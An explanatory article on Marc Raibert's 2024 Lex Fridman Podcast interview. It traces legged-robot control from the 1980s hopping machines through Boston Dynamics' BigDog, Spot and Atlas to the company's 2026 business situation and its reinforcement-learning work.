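# Marc Raibert's 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast interview on Boston Dynamics, robots and AI

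## The interview and the first hopping robots, 1974 to 1992

Marc Raibert, an engineer born in 1949, founded Boston Dynamics, which built the four-legged robots BigDog and Spot and the humanoid Atlas. He was the guest on episode 412 of the Lex Fridman Podcast on 16 February 2024. The interview lasted about an hour and three quarters. At the time, Raibert still sat on the Boston Dynamics board but no longer ran the company. Since 2022 he had led a separate research organization, the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, now called the Robotics and AI Institute.

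Raibert spends much of the conversation recounting history from memory, up to fifty years after the events, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Marc Raibert* gets some of the names wrong. Readers can still check most of this history against the dated reports that the Leg Laboratory, Raibert's research group on running robots, published from 1981 on.

### A robot arm, a slow hexapod and a suitcase

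Raibert's father had wanted to be an aerospace engineer but became an accountant, and the family basement was full of tools and electronics. Raibert studied electrical engineering at Northeastern University, then went to MIT as a graduate student in neurophysiology. The field disappointed him because he couldn't see how looking at single neurons would ever lead to an understanding of control or thought. He told Fridman that he became a roboticist on the day in 1974 when he followed a professor, Berthold Horn, back to Horn's lab after a class and saw a robot arm lying on a table in perhaps a thousand pieces.

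Raibert's interest in legged robots began a little later, at a conference on animal locomotion that he thinks was in Philadelphia. Among the talks on muscles and respiration, one engineer showed a six-legged robot that crept along with at least three feet always on the ground, which kept it steady. Raibert thought it was "wrong". He didn't name the robot, but Robert McGhee's hexapod at Ohio State University is a fair guess, since *Legged Robots* (Raibert, 1986) dates it to 1977 and describes 18 electric motors moving it a few yards a minute.

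McGhee's machine relied on static balance. Its centre of mass stayed above the polygon that its feet marked out on the ground, and it moved slowly enough that momentum could not carry it over the edge. Freeze such a robot at almost any moment and it stays up. Dynamic balance drops that requirement. The robot may tip, or leave the ground altogether, as long as each tip is short and the next step makes up for it. People and animals mostly move this way, and it lets them use footholds that are far apart, follow narrow paths and jump gaps. The price is that the controller has to predict. Geometry alone is no longer enough, as Raibert pointed out with the example of a fast vehicle whose weight sits too near its front feet: it topples if it stops suddenly. (He now wants robot hands to take similar risks.)

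After MIT, Raibert spent three years at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, where he got to know Ivan Sutherland, a pioneer of computer graphics. Sutherland encouraged him to start a project at Caltech, the lab's sister institution. Raibert listed three ideas, putting a pogo-stick robot between two that he had deliberately made dull. Sutherland picked the pogo stick and funded it with about $3,000 from his endowed chair. Raibert built the first model himself, but it didn't work.

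The two men took its skeleton to Washington anyway, in a Samsonite suitcase, and went from office to office at DARPA, the US defence research agency. There they found Craig Fields, a programme manager who later became the agency's director. Fields wanted to fund the project, and he sent $250,000 once Raibert had moved to Carnegie Mellon University in 1980. Both sums rest on Raibert's memory, but a written record supports the DARPA funding. *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion* (Raibert, 1983) was his second report to the agency and covered October 1981 to December 1982.

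Fridman asked Raibert whether he had foreseen where this work would lead. Raibert said he hadn't. He had wanted to understand the fundamentals of how animals work and to impress his colleagues if he could, and he wasn't thinking about practical machines. His published writing from the period is more ambitious. The 1986 article mentions the "sheer thrill" of machines that run, but the first serious reason it gives is mobility, because wheels and tracks can reach only about half of the earth's land. It also says legged vehicles would have industrial, agricultural and military uses. The two accounts are probably compatible, since Fridman asked about the beginning and the article came after four working machines and several years of defence funding.

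### Three controls for one leg

The hopper needed better engineering than Raibert could do himself, so he hired Ben Brown. Brown's first sketch had joints and springs everywhere and looked something like a kangaroo or an ostrich. Raibert saw it as his job to ask for something simpler. They ended up with a body on a single telescoping leg that had a spring but no knee or ankle. One actuator (the part that moves a joint) pushed along the leg, in series with the spring, and another swung the leg about the hip. A one-legged robot has no gait to coordinate, so balance is the main problem.

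The machine first floated on a tilted air table, which gave it about six feet of travel. It then moved to a tether that let it run around the room, bounce and pitch, but kept it from falling sideways. Raibert credited a researcher named Matsuoka with the first hopping machine, a one-legged device that bounced about once a second on a table tilted ten degrees, which reduced the effective pull of gravity to roughly a sixth of its usual strength.

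Raibert's control program controlled hopping height, forward speed and body angle separately and treated any effect of one on another as a disturbance. In *Experiments in Balance With a 2D One-Legged Hopping Machine*, Raibert and Brown (1984) found this scheme good enough for hopping in place, running at a chosen speed and leaping over obstacles.

A hopping robot's height depends on the energy in its bounce. During each hop, gravitational potential energy becomes kinetic energy as the robot falls, then is stored in the compressed spring and returned on the way up. Leaving forward motion aside, all of the energy is potential at the top of the hop, so measuring the height gives the total. Each bounce loses some energy, which the leg actuator replaces with a thrust while the foot is on the ground. Higher hops lose more energy, so with a fixed thrust the robot settles at the height where the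 energy lost equals the energy added. A stronger thrust makes it hop higher.

Forward speed depends on where the foot lands. Suppose it lands exactly halfway along the stretch that the body will cover while the foot is down. For the first half of that stretch the body is behind the foot and the leg pushes it backwards; for the second half it is ahead of the foot and the leg pushes it forwards. The pushes cancel, and the robot takes off at the speed at which it landed. The lab called this spot the neutral point. Raibert, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion*, give the full rule behind the hoppers in the papers of 1984 to 1986:

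foot offset = speed × stance time / 2 + gain × (speed − desired speed)

The offset is how far forward of the robot's centre of gravity the foot lands. Stance time is how long the foot will stay on the ground, which the program assumes will match the previous stance. Half the product of speed and stance time estimates the neutral point, and the remaining term corrects an error in speed. The gain, measured in seconds, sets the strength of that correction.

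In this example with invented numbers, the robot is moving at 1.0 m/s, its stance lasts 0.2 s, the desired speed is 0.8 m/s and the gain is 0.05 s. The neutral point is 1.0 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.10 m ahead and the correction is 0.05 × (1.0 − 0.8) = 0.01 m, so the foot should land 0.11 m ahead.

That extra centimetre slows the robot because the body now travels about 11 cm before it passes over the foot and only about 9 cm afterwards. The leg pushes the body backwards for longer than forwards, so the robot leaves the ground more slowly than it arrived. The same rule starts a run. When the robot is hopping on the spot and the desired speed is 0.8 m/s, the neutral point is directly below the centre of gravity and the correction is −0.04 m. The foot therefore lands 4 cm behind the centre of gravity, and the body tips forward. The program computes a new offset during every flight, so no single hop has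 to get the speed exactly right.

That leaves the angle of the body. A small spin would add up from hop to hop until the hip joint ran out of travel. While the foot is on the ground, the hip actuator applies a torque that works like a damped spring:

hip torque = −a × (body angle − desired angle) − b × (rate of rotation)

where a and b are constants that the engineers choose. Raibert told Fridman that this works only with the foot down, and that in the air "the physics don't work out". A torque at the hip in flight turns the body one way and the leg the other, while the angular momentum of the whole robot stays what it was at take-off. Once the leg swings back to where it has to land, the body swings back as well. On the ground, the robot's weight presses on the foot and keeps it from slipping, so the ground can supply a turning force from outside and the correction lasts. The lab later ran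 into the flight problem on a two-legged machine. Just after take-off, the torques that stopped the trailing leg upset the body's angle, and the engineers reduced the trouble by moving the two legs as mirror images, so that one reaction cancelled the other.

Raibert also considered alternatives to this division of labour. In the report to DARPA for 1982, he compared three ways of controlling horizontal motion in simulation: only placing the foot, placing it and then sweeping the leg during stance, and placing it and then correcting the body's angle during stance. The hoppers used the third. Their control was not highly tuned. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Raibert called it "a sketch of a solution" that others later improved. He had written in 1986 that the details of the algorithms mattered less than the split into three parts.

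### From one leg to a somersault

Raibert called the move from hopping in a plane to hopping in three dimensions "scary". Films of a kangaroo on a treadmill suggested a solution, because nearly all of the animal's movement lies in one vertical plane even though it hops in three-dimensional space. Sesh Murthy, a member of the group, realised that the directions of travel and gravity define that plane at every stride. The three existing controls still worked within the plane, and the robot could steer by placing its foot a little to one side, which turned the plane.

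The resulting one-legged machine ran on an open floor with nothing holding it up. Raibert, Chepponis and Brown reported "surprisingly little additional complication" in *Experiments in Balance With a 3D One-Legged Hopping Machine* (1984). This fits what Raibert told Fridman forty years later, that it turned out not to be that hard. Raibert, Brown and colleagues reported in *Dynamically Stable Legged Locomotion Progress Report* (1983) that the machine had a top speed of 2.2 m/s (4.8 mph) and kept its balance when disturbed.

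Going from one leg to two mostly meant keeping track of which leg was on the ground. A running biped has only one foot down at a time, so Jessica Hodgins and Jeff Koechling's program applied the one-leg controls to that leg and kept the other short and out of the way. For four legs, the group borrowed Sutherland's idea of a "virtual leg". In a trot, diagonal pairs of legs strike the ground together. If the controller makes each pair act like a single leg, the quadruped can be controlled as a biped, which the group already knew how to do. Raibert, Chepponis and Brown titled their 1986 paper on the approach *Running on Four Legs As Though They Were One*.

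The two-legged machine, still on a tether, reached 9.5 mph in 1985, 11.5 mph in 1986 and eventually 13.1 mph with longer, stiffer legs.

It also did flips. A robot in the air can't change its angular momentum, and gravity fixes the rest of its path, so the launch has to get two quantities to agree:

rotation rate × flight time = one full turn

If take-off and landing are at the same height, flight time is twice the upward speed at take-off divided by the acceleration of gravity. A higher jump lasts longer, so the robot can spin more slowly. At 500 degrees a second, a full turn takes 0.72 s and requires an upward speed of about 3.5 m/s. At that spin rate, a robot that lands 0.05 s early is 25 degrees short of upright.

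Hodgins and Raibert made the tethered biped flip by altering three steps in an ordinary run. The robot landed on both feet, thrust upwards while pitching its body forward, shortened its legs to tuck, extended them again and ran on. The program played back a fixed pattern of actuator commands alongside the normal running controls. When every component was working properly, nine out of ten flips succeeded.

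Raibert's student Robert Playter, a gymnast who later became chief executive of Boston Dynamics, got a free-standing biped to do a somersault. (He is evidently the "Ron Robert" of the transcript.) Raibert told Fridman that the calculation in three dimensions is really the same, with balance in the other directions added, and that this robot needed to tuck to turn fast enough. *Dynamic Legged Locomotion in Robots and Animals* (Raibert, Playter and colleagues, 1995) describes a harder job. The tethered robot had also tucked, but the feedback during the flight was new.

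The free robot's run-up varied too much for a fixed pattern of commands, so the program kept comparing the remaining flight time with the remaining rotation and changed the length of the legs to speed up or slow down the spin, as a skater does with the arms. Extending the legs fully from their shortest length slowed the rotation only to 81 percent of its earlier rate. To allow for errors in the predicted landing time, the program also swept the feet so that they stayed in a good landing position just before and after the expected landing. A wide stance at take-off and landing limited sideways tilt. On its best day, the robot landed and kept running in seven out of ten attempts.

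Raibert hedged nearly all of his dates in the interview. Against the lab's own lists of milestones they hold up well.

| Machine | Raibert's date in 2024 | Date in the lab's reports |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper on a tether | about 1982 | 1982 |
| Free-standing one-legged hopper | 1983 | 1983 |
| Quadruped | built about 1984 or 1985, "really only got going" about 1986 | trotting in 1984; trotting, pacing and bounding in 1987 |
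| Somersault on a tether | about 1985 or 1986 | 1986 |
| Free-standing somersault | none given, but "at MIT" | 1992 |

Raibert's recollection differs most from the lab's dates on the quadruped, which according to the lab was trotting about two years before he remembers it really getting going. Fridman assumed the Leg Laboratory began at MIT, and Raibert correctly told him it began at Carnegie Mellon. The lab's reports place it at Carnegie Mellon from 1981 to 1986 and at MIT from 1987.

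All of these robots depended on equipment that stayed in the laboratory. The quadruped was connected by hoses to a hydraulic pump across the room, and its computer, a VAX the size of a large cabinet, had its own air-conditioned room. The pump for the tethered biped ran on a 7.5 kW motor. The free-standing biped of 1992 carried some of its own processors but still got its power through a cable. Raibert founded Boston Dynamics that same year, and more than a decade passed before one of his running robots, BigDog, carried its own engine and computer into the woods.

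## How Boston Dynamics built BigDog, Spot and Atlas, 1992 to 2026

Boston Dynamics began with simulation software that Raibert brought from MIT. The software modeled how bodies move under forces, and he planned to use it for things other than robots. The early project he described most fully on the Lex Fridman Podcast was a late-1990s trainer for surgeons. The surgeon looked down into a mirror at a computer-drawn patient and worked beneath the mirror with instruments attached to force-feedback devices, which push back against the hand. The exercise was to stitch together two tubes, such as blood vessels, without tearing the tissue or touching it in the wrong place.

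At a trade show the company posted everyone's scores on its surgical simulator, and surgeons kept coming back to beat one another, but none would pay for it. Raibert had expected surgeons to buy training, but they thought the company should pay them for their expertise. Hospitals might have bought it, but a firm of 12 to 15 people with no investors had no way to sell to them. Raibert and "Rob" (evidently Playter) gave up on the idea, although they had already built a second simulator, for knee surgery.

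Sony brought the company back to robots. Its robot dog, Aibo, moved slowly, so Boston Dynamics replaced its legs with ones of its own and got it to run. The two teams met every week for several years over six digital phone lines, with video at about ten frames a second. The running Aibo was so small that it seemed to scamper, and it was interesting to watch only in slow motion. This bothered Raibert, who had judged his machines through a viewfinder since the first hopping robots.

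### BigDog on the trail

BigDog dates from 2005 and came out of Biodynotics ("biodynamics" in the transcript), a DARPA programme under Alan Rudolph. Raibert thinks DARPA received 42 proposals and funded three, including BigDog and a climbing robot called RiSE.

The Leg Laboratory's quadruped could already do many of the things that BigDog did, but it relied on a pump and computer that stayed in the building, while BigDog had to carry everything. BigDog's gasoline engine drove a pump that put oil under pressure, and valves let the oil into cylinders that moved the joints. This arrangement is attractive because even a small piston can exert a large force. At 200 times atmospheric pressure, a piston with an area of one square centimetre pushes with about 2,000 newtons, enough to hold up 200 kg.

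BigDog was also Raibert's first robot with knees. A knee that bends while pushing against the ground, as in a landing, has to absorb energy, which engineers call negative work. A spring can store that energy and return it, but BigDog's knees had no way to store it, so landings used a lot of energy. BigDog still had pogo-stick springs lower in its legs. Spot, a later robot, had no such springs.

DARPA's milestone for BigDog was the Guadalcanal Trail, a difficult path through the woods at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. Raibert gave much of the credit for getting the robot that far to Martin Buehler, an engineer he hired from McGill University. BigDog balanced itself and placed its own feet on the trail, but it had no useful vision, so a skilled operator walked close by and steered. If the operator chose a bad path, the robot got stuck. Some years later the team returned with an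 electric forerunner of Spot, and a complete amateur drove it up and down the trail on the first attempt. Raibert credited better controls, so the operator's skill had evidently made up for much of what the controls lacked on the earlier visits.

He also said homes and offices turned out to be harder than the woods. On a hillside, the robot can take any route that avoids the obstacles, and nobody minds if it damages the ground. Indoors, it must not scuff the floor or bang into walls.

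The next machine, LS3, was a larger pack robot for the military. Boston Dynamics designed it to carry 400 pounds and once loaded it with about 1,000. The company had two, and at one point had one carry the other. Raibert said the clip of this was 20 years old, which can't be right, because that would make LS3 older than BigDog. LS3 could walk about 20 miles on a tank of fuel, but gasoline engines are noisy, and the noise helped keep the pack robots out of combat service.

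Noise was also a problem with WildCat, a galloping quadruped whose go-kart engine drew complaints from three buildings away. WildCat reached 19 mph, the fastest of Raibert's free-running robots. He agreed with Fridman that it was the fastest robot he had ever built, but the company's Cheetah reached 28 mph in 2012 on a treadmill with external power.

### Spot and the argument for hydraulics

Google bought Boston Dynamics in December 2013, and Google's co-founder Larry Page came up with the idea for Spot. By then the engineers had a quadruped with a battery-powered motor that drove a pump, but oil still moved the legs. Page asked in a meeting whether they could make one that weighed 60 pounds and would be less intimidating in a house with people in it, and Raibert said yes. Raibert called the prototype the first all-electric robot. That is true of the line of larger quadrupeds that began with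 BigDog, but the company's small research robot LittleDog already had electric motors in its legs. The Spot that the company showed in 2016 weighed 55 pounds.

Raibert told Fridman that he still loved hydraulics, even though he had given it up, and that it was a pity people found it old-fashioned or "icky". His main evidence for the technology was the power unit in Atlas, the company's humanoid, which was the size of a football, weighed 5 kg and produced 5 kW. The unit held a motor, a pump, filters, valves and a heat exchanger. He also argued that the basic design of hydraulic valves had changed little since the 1950s, when engineers developed them for aircraft, and that his own engineers had made them smaller, lighter and more efficient. He expected further gains.

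In April 2024, two months after the interview, Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas and replaced it with an all-electric one. The company said the new robot would be stronger than any earlier version and have a wider range of motion. The claim about strength challenges Raibert's case for hydraulics, because he said that what they did best was provide strength at low weight.

Raibert's figure of one kilowatt per kilogram leaves out the battery, the cylinders and the energy lost on the way to the joints. To use invented numbers, if the pump supplies oil at 200 bar and a lightly loaded joint needs only 50, the valve in a simple system turns the difference into heat, and three quarters of the energy in that oil never reaches the joint. Better valves reduce this loss, though he didn't say by how much, and a motor at each joint avoids it.

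Raibert admitted that it is very hard to keep a hydraulic robot from ever leaking. A research group with a repair crew can tolerate leaks more easily than a car factory can. Motors also suit mechanical designs that are awkward to build with hydraulic cylinders. According to IT之家's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), a Chinese technology report, the joints of the production Atlas can rotate fully. The robot has 56 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), lifts up to 50 kg, runs for about four hours and walks to a charging station to change its own battery.

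### How Atlas keeps its balance

Raibert avoided humanoids at first because he cared about what a robot could do and thought much of the appeal of a human shape was cosmetic. He changed his mind after the company built some and he saw how strongly they affected people, including engineers.

Humanoids are harder to control than quadrupeds, as Robert Playter explained in his 2023 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. Quadrupeds have a heavy, rigid body and light legs, so swinging a leg hardly disturbs the body and a simplified model is enough. A humanoid's legs are heavy enough that every swing moves the rest of the robot, and holding a heavy object changes the balance again.

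Natural walking was especially hard to achieve. The customer for PETMAN, a humanoid for testing chemical protection suits, wanted it to walk like a person, with the heel landing first and the leg straightening fully. A straight leg can't get any longer, so the robot temporarily loses one of the directions in which it can push. The company's early simplified models handled this badly. Playter said that good walking took 10 to 15 years and that he first saw it on Atlas in 2022. But in 2024 Raibert still thought that Atlas ran more like a person than it walked.

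Both men gave much of the credit for the robots' later performances to model predictive control. The hoppers had three separate rules, each of which corrected one error. Model predictive control instead uses a physical model of the whole robot, and it works in a loop:

1. Sensors measure the joint angles and the body's position, speed and tilt, along with any obstacles and footholds ahead.
2. The program computes how the robot would move over the next second or so under different choices of force, posture and footstep.
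3. It rejects choices that are physically impossible, such as a foot pulling on the ground, and looks for the one with the lowest cost.
4. The robot carries out only the first part of that motion.
5. A fraction of a second later, the program starts again from wherever the robot has actually got to.

In a typical version, the cost to minimise is

total over the horizon of: (error in motion)² + weight × (effort)²

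The horizon is the stretch of future that the program considers. The error is the difference between the predicted and desired motion, and the engineers choose the weight to set how much effort the robot should put into reducing it. A simpler, faster loop runs beneath this planning loop and controls the force at each joint about a thousand times a second.

For Spot, Raibert put the horizon at a second or a second and a half, and at most a couple of seconds, with a new calculation perhaps every tenth of a second. He contrasted this with plain feedback, which corrects for where the robot is now and which he called "backward looking". (The transcript prints "sing", where he evidently said "servoing".)

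A robot walking towards a ledge at 1 m/s shows why the horizon matters. If it can slow down by at most 4 m/s² without slipping or tipping, it needs 0.25 s and 12.5 cm to stop. With a horizon of 0.1 s, the program's predictions cover only the next 10 cm, so by the time they include the ledge, the robot can no longer stop short of it. A horizon of one second leaves ample time to stop. A much longer one would require more computation, which has to finish in time to be useful, and the next bump may make the extra predictions wrong.

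A somersault requires planning further ahead, because the robot has to take off with enough momentum and rotation to make a good landing possible. Playter's account of the backflip suggests how this fits with a planning loop of a second or two. The engineers plan the flip in advance, and the controller adjusts it if the robot takes off slightly wrong. The controller can't change the robot's momentum in mid-air, but it can work out, for example, how a different arm movement would alter the landing. Playter added that the engineers had adjusted the trajectories of earlier flips almost manually, and that they "definitely broke a few robots".

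A video of Atlas bounding up three large steps, probably *Parkour Atlas* from 2018, took 109 tries over about six weeks, or two to three a day, and engineers changed the program between tries. Some failures had nothing to do with climbing, such as when the robot collapsed as soon as someone pressed go, misjudged where the step was, or broke and sprayed oil everywhere. Raibert advised budgeting for spare parts and a repair crew, and he criticised people who keep a "gold-plated" robot on the shelf for fear of damaging it.

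### What the videos leave out

Raibert said that once Atlas had managed the steps, it succeeded a high percentage of the time, so showing a good run wasn't cheating. He may well be right, but he gave no percentage, and viewers of the Atlas video have no success rate like the ones the Leg Laboratory had published for its somersaults.

Raibert had the final edit on most of the company's videos until about 2020 or 2021. His rule was to do something worth showing and then show it, without titles or explanation. He also believed in showing failure. With the first three-dimensional hopper, he had learned that footage of hopping alone didn't impress people, and that they appreciated the balance only after seeing how quickly the machine fell over. The later films of engineers shoving a door against Spot, or dragging it back down the stairs by a rope, work the same way. They give evidence that the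 robot can cope with at least the kinds of interference shown.

The rule against explanation caused trouble with BigDog, because critics objected that the videos didn't make clear that a person was driving. Raibert replied that his team had wanted to show a machine using its legs to get up a hill, while the critics were thinking about autonomy. He said he now understood the objection and that the company had "always tried to be honest". There's no reason to doubt his intention, but people who see a robot walking through the woods in a video with no caption will naturally assume that it is finding its own way. On the Guadalcanal Trail, the operator was guiding it.

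Raibert explained that in almost all of the dances in the company's videos, the robot follows a fixed timetable. Once someone presses go, it performs its part to the end without listening to the music or watching anyone else.

The videos worked extremely well as publicity. Raibert remembered interviewing a salesman whose firm had good products that nobody had heard of. The salesman said that everybody knew Boston Dynamics even though it had no products.

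### Robots at work

By February 2024, Raibert told Fridman, there were 1,500 Spots "out there", many of them in daily use. He thought robots like these were very close to commercially viable, but not quite there. Apart from the fixed arms in factories, he thought, warehouses were probably the only place where anybody made money from robots.

Raibert was right about warehouses, at least for his old company. Stretch, its warehouse robot, is an arm with suction pads on a wheeled base. By December 2026 the fleet had unloaded more than 50 million boxes from trailers and containers and was handling about 800,000 a week, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). Customers include DHL, Gap and Maersk.

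Companies also pay for Spot, which inspects equipment and reads gauges in semiconductor plants and food factories. Intel is among its largest customers. Amanda McMaster, the company's finance chief, put the price at about $100,000 for the basic robot and up to $300,000 with equipment (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*). Raibert had called Spots "pretty expensive" and said that they didn't have to be. The basic model cost $74,500 when it went on general sale in 2020, or roughly $93,000 in 2025 money, so its price has not fallen even after adjusting for inflation.

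The company as a whole was still losing money. 虎嗅网's *波士顿动力任命AI老将罗希特·普拉萨德为新任CEO，加速Physical AI商业化* (2026), from a Chinese business outlet, puts its losses for 2021 to 2025 at about 8.5 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion), including 2.64 billion yuan in 2025. The losses presumably include some of the cost of developing Atlas, so they don't mean that Spot or Stretch sells at a loss. Still, "very close" looks optimistic for the business Raibert knew best.

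### Robots planned

Raibert's hope for cheaper robots depended on Hyundai, which had agreed in December 2020 to buy 80 percent of Boston Dynamics from SoftBank, the Japanese investment group. In July 2026 SoftBank exercised an option to sell its last 9.65 percent for $325 million (Stanciuc, 2026, *Hyundai to buy SoftBank's last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*). Hyundai's "full ownership" included 22.5 percent that belonged to its executive chair, Chung Euisun, while companies in the group held most of the rest (Nam, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*).

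Hyundai's plans centre on Atlas. The training centre at its car plant in Georgia went into full operation in September 2026, after a pilot that began in June. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*, describes the centre as a copy of a production site where Atlas learns to prepare materials and sort parts into the order the assembly line needs them. For now, trainers teach the robots by remote control. Hyundai intends to start using Atlas to sort parts in 2028 and to do assembly work from 2030. It plans to place about 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia factories over the next few years, and to build a US factory that could make 30,000 robots a year.

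None of those 25,000 robots was doing regular production work by late 2026. *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics* (Jones, 2026) cites former employees who said the company was making roughly four Atlases a month. The planned factory would make more than 600 times as many. Boston Dynamics answered that it was switching from the prototype to the production version and expanding quickly. That is a fair reason not to extrapolate from four a month, but the gap is still very large. McMaster gave a different target of about 50,000 robots across Hyundai and Kia sites, though that figure may include other models or later orders.

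The plan for cutting costs is more specific. McMaster said that actuators make up about 70 percent of the cost of an Atlas's parts, and that Hyundai Mobis, the group's parts maker, will supply them at cost. This is close to what Raibert had in mind, although some of the saving comes from a sister company giving up its profit rather than from skill in manufacturing. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now*, reports outside estimates that an Atlas costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build and might cost $30,000 once the company has made 50,000. If the company had made about 100 so far, the cost would have to fall by about 15 percent each time total production doubled. The costs of other manufactured goods have fallen that fast. Demand is more doubtful, because Atlas may not become useful enough, soon enough, for anyone to want 50,000.

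Competitors have a head start. 虎嗅网 reports that a humanoid from the American company Figure has moved more than 90,000 parts at a BMW plant, and that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers in warehouses. Former employees told Jones that the Boston Dynamics board had become critical of the company's shrinking lead and pushed executives out. Playter retired as chief executive in February 2026, and the chief operating and strategy officers left after him. The technology chief, Aaron Saunders, went to Google DeepMind.

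McMaster ran the company until 7 October, when Rohit Prasad took over. Prasad had been head scientist for Alexa and artificial general intelligence at Amazon, and his background is mainly in AI, not robotics. That fits what Raibert told Fridman in early 2024: the biggest barrier to commercial success, even for robots that move well, was probably "the lack of the cognitive side".

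## What Raibert says robots lack, and what has been built since, 2022 to 2026

Raibert divides intelligence into two parts. Athletic intelligence covers mechanical design, real-time control, balance and the use of the hands. He thought Boston Dynamics had set the standard for it. Cognitive intelligence covers understanding a situation, planning, and learning a job without detailed programming. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he gave an example from that morning. He had a meeting at 9:30 and Google Maps estimated a 20-minute walk, so he decided to leave home at nine. He called this "simple intelligence" and said robots had little of it, which is why skilled people have to spend so long programming them.

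The division between cognitive AI and athletic AI goes back at least to August 2022, when Hyundai and Boston Dynamics launched the institute with more than $400 million. The Robot Report listed both among the institute's four areas of work, along with hardware design and ethics. Ackerman's *Q&A: Marc Raibert on the Boston Dynamics AI Institute* (2022), an IEEE Spectrum interview from that month, describes the institute's stated goal as solving the hardest problems in building advanced robots.

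Raibert repeated the diagnosis in 2023, when he told TIME that robots were "as dumb as toasters". He said that a person going to the airport plans backwards from the time they need to be there, and that he wanted robots that could do the same. Kirsner (2025), in *Marc Raibert on the Converging Fields of AI and Robotics*, quotes him comparing robots to doorknobs and toasters again in October 2024, at an event run by InnoLead, a publication for corporate innovators.

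The walk and the airport trip are no longer good examples. In early 2024, language models could already work out when to leave for a meeting, and they are much better at planning now. A robot still has to find the door, open it and get down the steps without hitting anyone.

Raibert's later emphasis is closer to this. According to *Dynamic robots that learn*, Web Summit's AI-written summary of his 2026 talk in Vancouver, he discussed Moravec's paradox, in which physical skills that come easily to people remain hard for machines while AI advances quickly on cognitive tasks.

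This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the cognitive side was probably the biggest barrier, partly because the boundary between athletic and cognitive AI is unclear. Hands belong to the athletic side, and he told Fridman that nobody understood much about how people rotate an object without looking, or tell by touch what is in a pocket. He has put perception on both sides. He told TIME that picking out his family among 300 people on a beach was part of athletic AI, but he gave Fridman the understanding of a scene as an example of cognitive AI. Robots are weak at both handling objects and perception, so his claim is hard to test until someone specifies which side each belongs to.

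### Learning a job by watching

In the institute's "Watch, Understand, Do" project, a robot watches a person do a task, splits it into steps, matches each step to a skill and then does the task itself. Raibert called this on-the-job training for robots and admitted that it was "sort of science fiction".

The team began with simple bicycle repairs, such as fitting a seat. A person would probably describe four steps: pick up the seat, line up the tubes, slide one into the other, and close the latch that holds it in place. A video shows continuous motion without these divisions, and Raibert thought that working out where one step ends and the next begins was a creative act.

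The splitting matters because a robot that only repeats the path of the person's hand will push the seat into empty air if the bicycle is five centimetres to the left. A robot that has identified the step as "put this tube into that one" can look for the tube. It then needs a skill for sliding tubes together, including what to do when they jam. In early 2024 the team was working mainly on the watching and splitting, and developing some of the skills separately.

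Fridman asked whether a robot could do this without an explicit model of a bicycle. Raibert thought so, and compared it with entering a room. Robots usually build a map of obstacles and open space before they move, but he and Fridman had walked into the studio and adjusted a chair without anyone describing the room. For Raibert, intelligence meant understanding a situation that nobody had explained.

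"Inspect, Diagnose, Fix" applies the same ambition to broken machines. Spot already collected temperatures, gauge readings and sounds in factories, which helped to show whether equipment was healthy, but the robots didn't interpret the data or repair anything. Raibert wanted a robot that could examine a machine, find the fault and fix it, as a dishwasher repairer does. In October 2024 he went further and imagined a robot that analyses and repairs itself, a goal he put five to ten years away.

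Both projects need better hands, and Raibert thought the field had been too cautious about manipulation for 50 years. Robots usually work out an object's shape, position the hand carefully around it, grip, and only then move. He saw the same mistake in the six-legged robot that never lifted more than three of its feet at once. People juggle objects in their fingers and hug several at once. His friend Matt Mason, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, once analysed a film of the television cook Julia Child and found about 40 ways of handling food, including nudging, rolling and flattening. Raibert said none of them was a grasp. He conceded that robots that handled objects this way would work badly for a while, and that the idea might never succeed.

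To make sure such long projects are progressing, Raibert uses what he calls "stepping stones to moonshots". In his view, a team should never go more than about a year without a tangible result, even if that result solves only a simplified version of the problem. The one-legged hopper was one such stepping stone.

### Why pixels are not like words

The interview took place a little over a year after the release of ChatGPT, and Raibert was interested in machine learning but wary of the optimism around it. A language model takes in and produces tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token carries some meaning, and people have written trillions of them. Raibert pointed out that robots have no equivalent. You can tell almost nothing about a bicycle from the brightness of a single pixel, which changes when a cloud passes.

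He also thought the most impressive robot performances still came mostly from "traditional" methods, especially model predictive control, which uses a physical model to plan about a second ahead. Atlas was his main example. But he expected these methods to be combined with learning. He mentioned some "incredible" learning work on Atlas that the company might not have shown yet, and he had hired Marco Hutter, a leader in reinforcement learning for robots, to work half-time directing an office in Zurich.

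In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control a robot by trial and error, usually in simulation, using a numerical reward that measures how well it did. The result is a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into commands. Most of the computing happens during training, so the moving robot only has to calculate the network's output instead of searching for a good motion, as it would with model predictive control.

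### Teaching Spot to run

In the institute's paper *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy that let Spot run at 5.2 m/s (11.6 mph), at times with all four feet off the ground. With its standard controller, Spot's top speed is about 1.7 m/s.

The policy has no camera. Its inputs are the body's speed, rotation and tilt, the speed and direction that the operator wants, the angle and speed of each of the 12 leg joints, and its own previous output. Fifty times a second it produces a number for each joint, which a simple rule turns into a torque:

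torque = 60 × (0.2 × output + default angle − current angle) − 1.5 × joint speed

Angles are in radians and torque is in newton metres. Suppose a joint is at its default angle, turning at 2 radians a second, and the policy outputs 1. The torque is 60 × 0.2 − 1.5 × 2 = 9 newton metres. This is a damped spring, like the one that held the hopper's body upright in the 1980s, but the network now sets where each spring pulls.

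The simulated Spot was rewarded for matching the requested speed and penalised for slipping, stamping its feet, tilting or using too much torque. Other reward terms encouraged a particular gait. So the engineers still put plenty of their own judgement into the training. They also varied the ground friction, changed the robot's weight by up to 2.5 kg either way and shoved it at random. An attempt ended after 20 seconds, or earlier if the robot touched the ground with anything but its feet.

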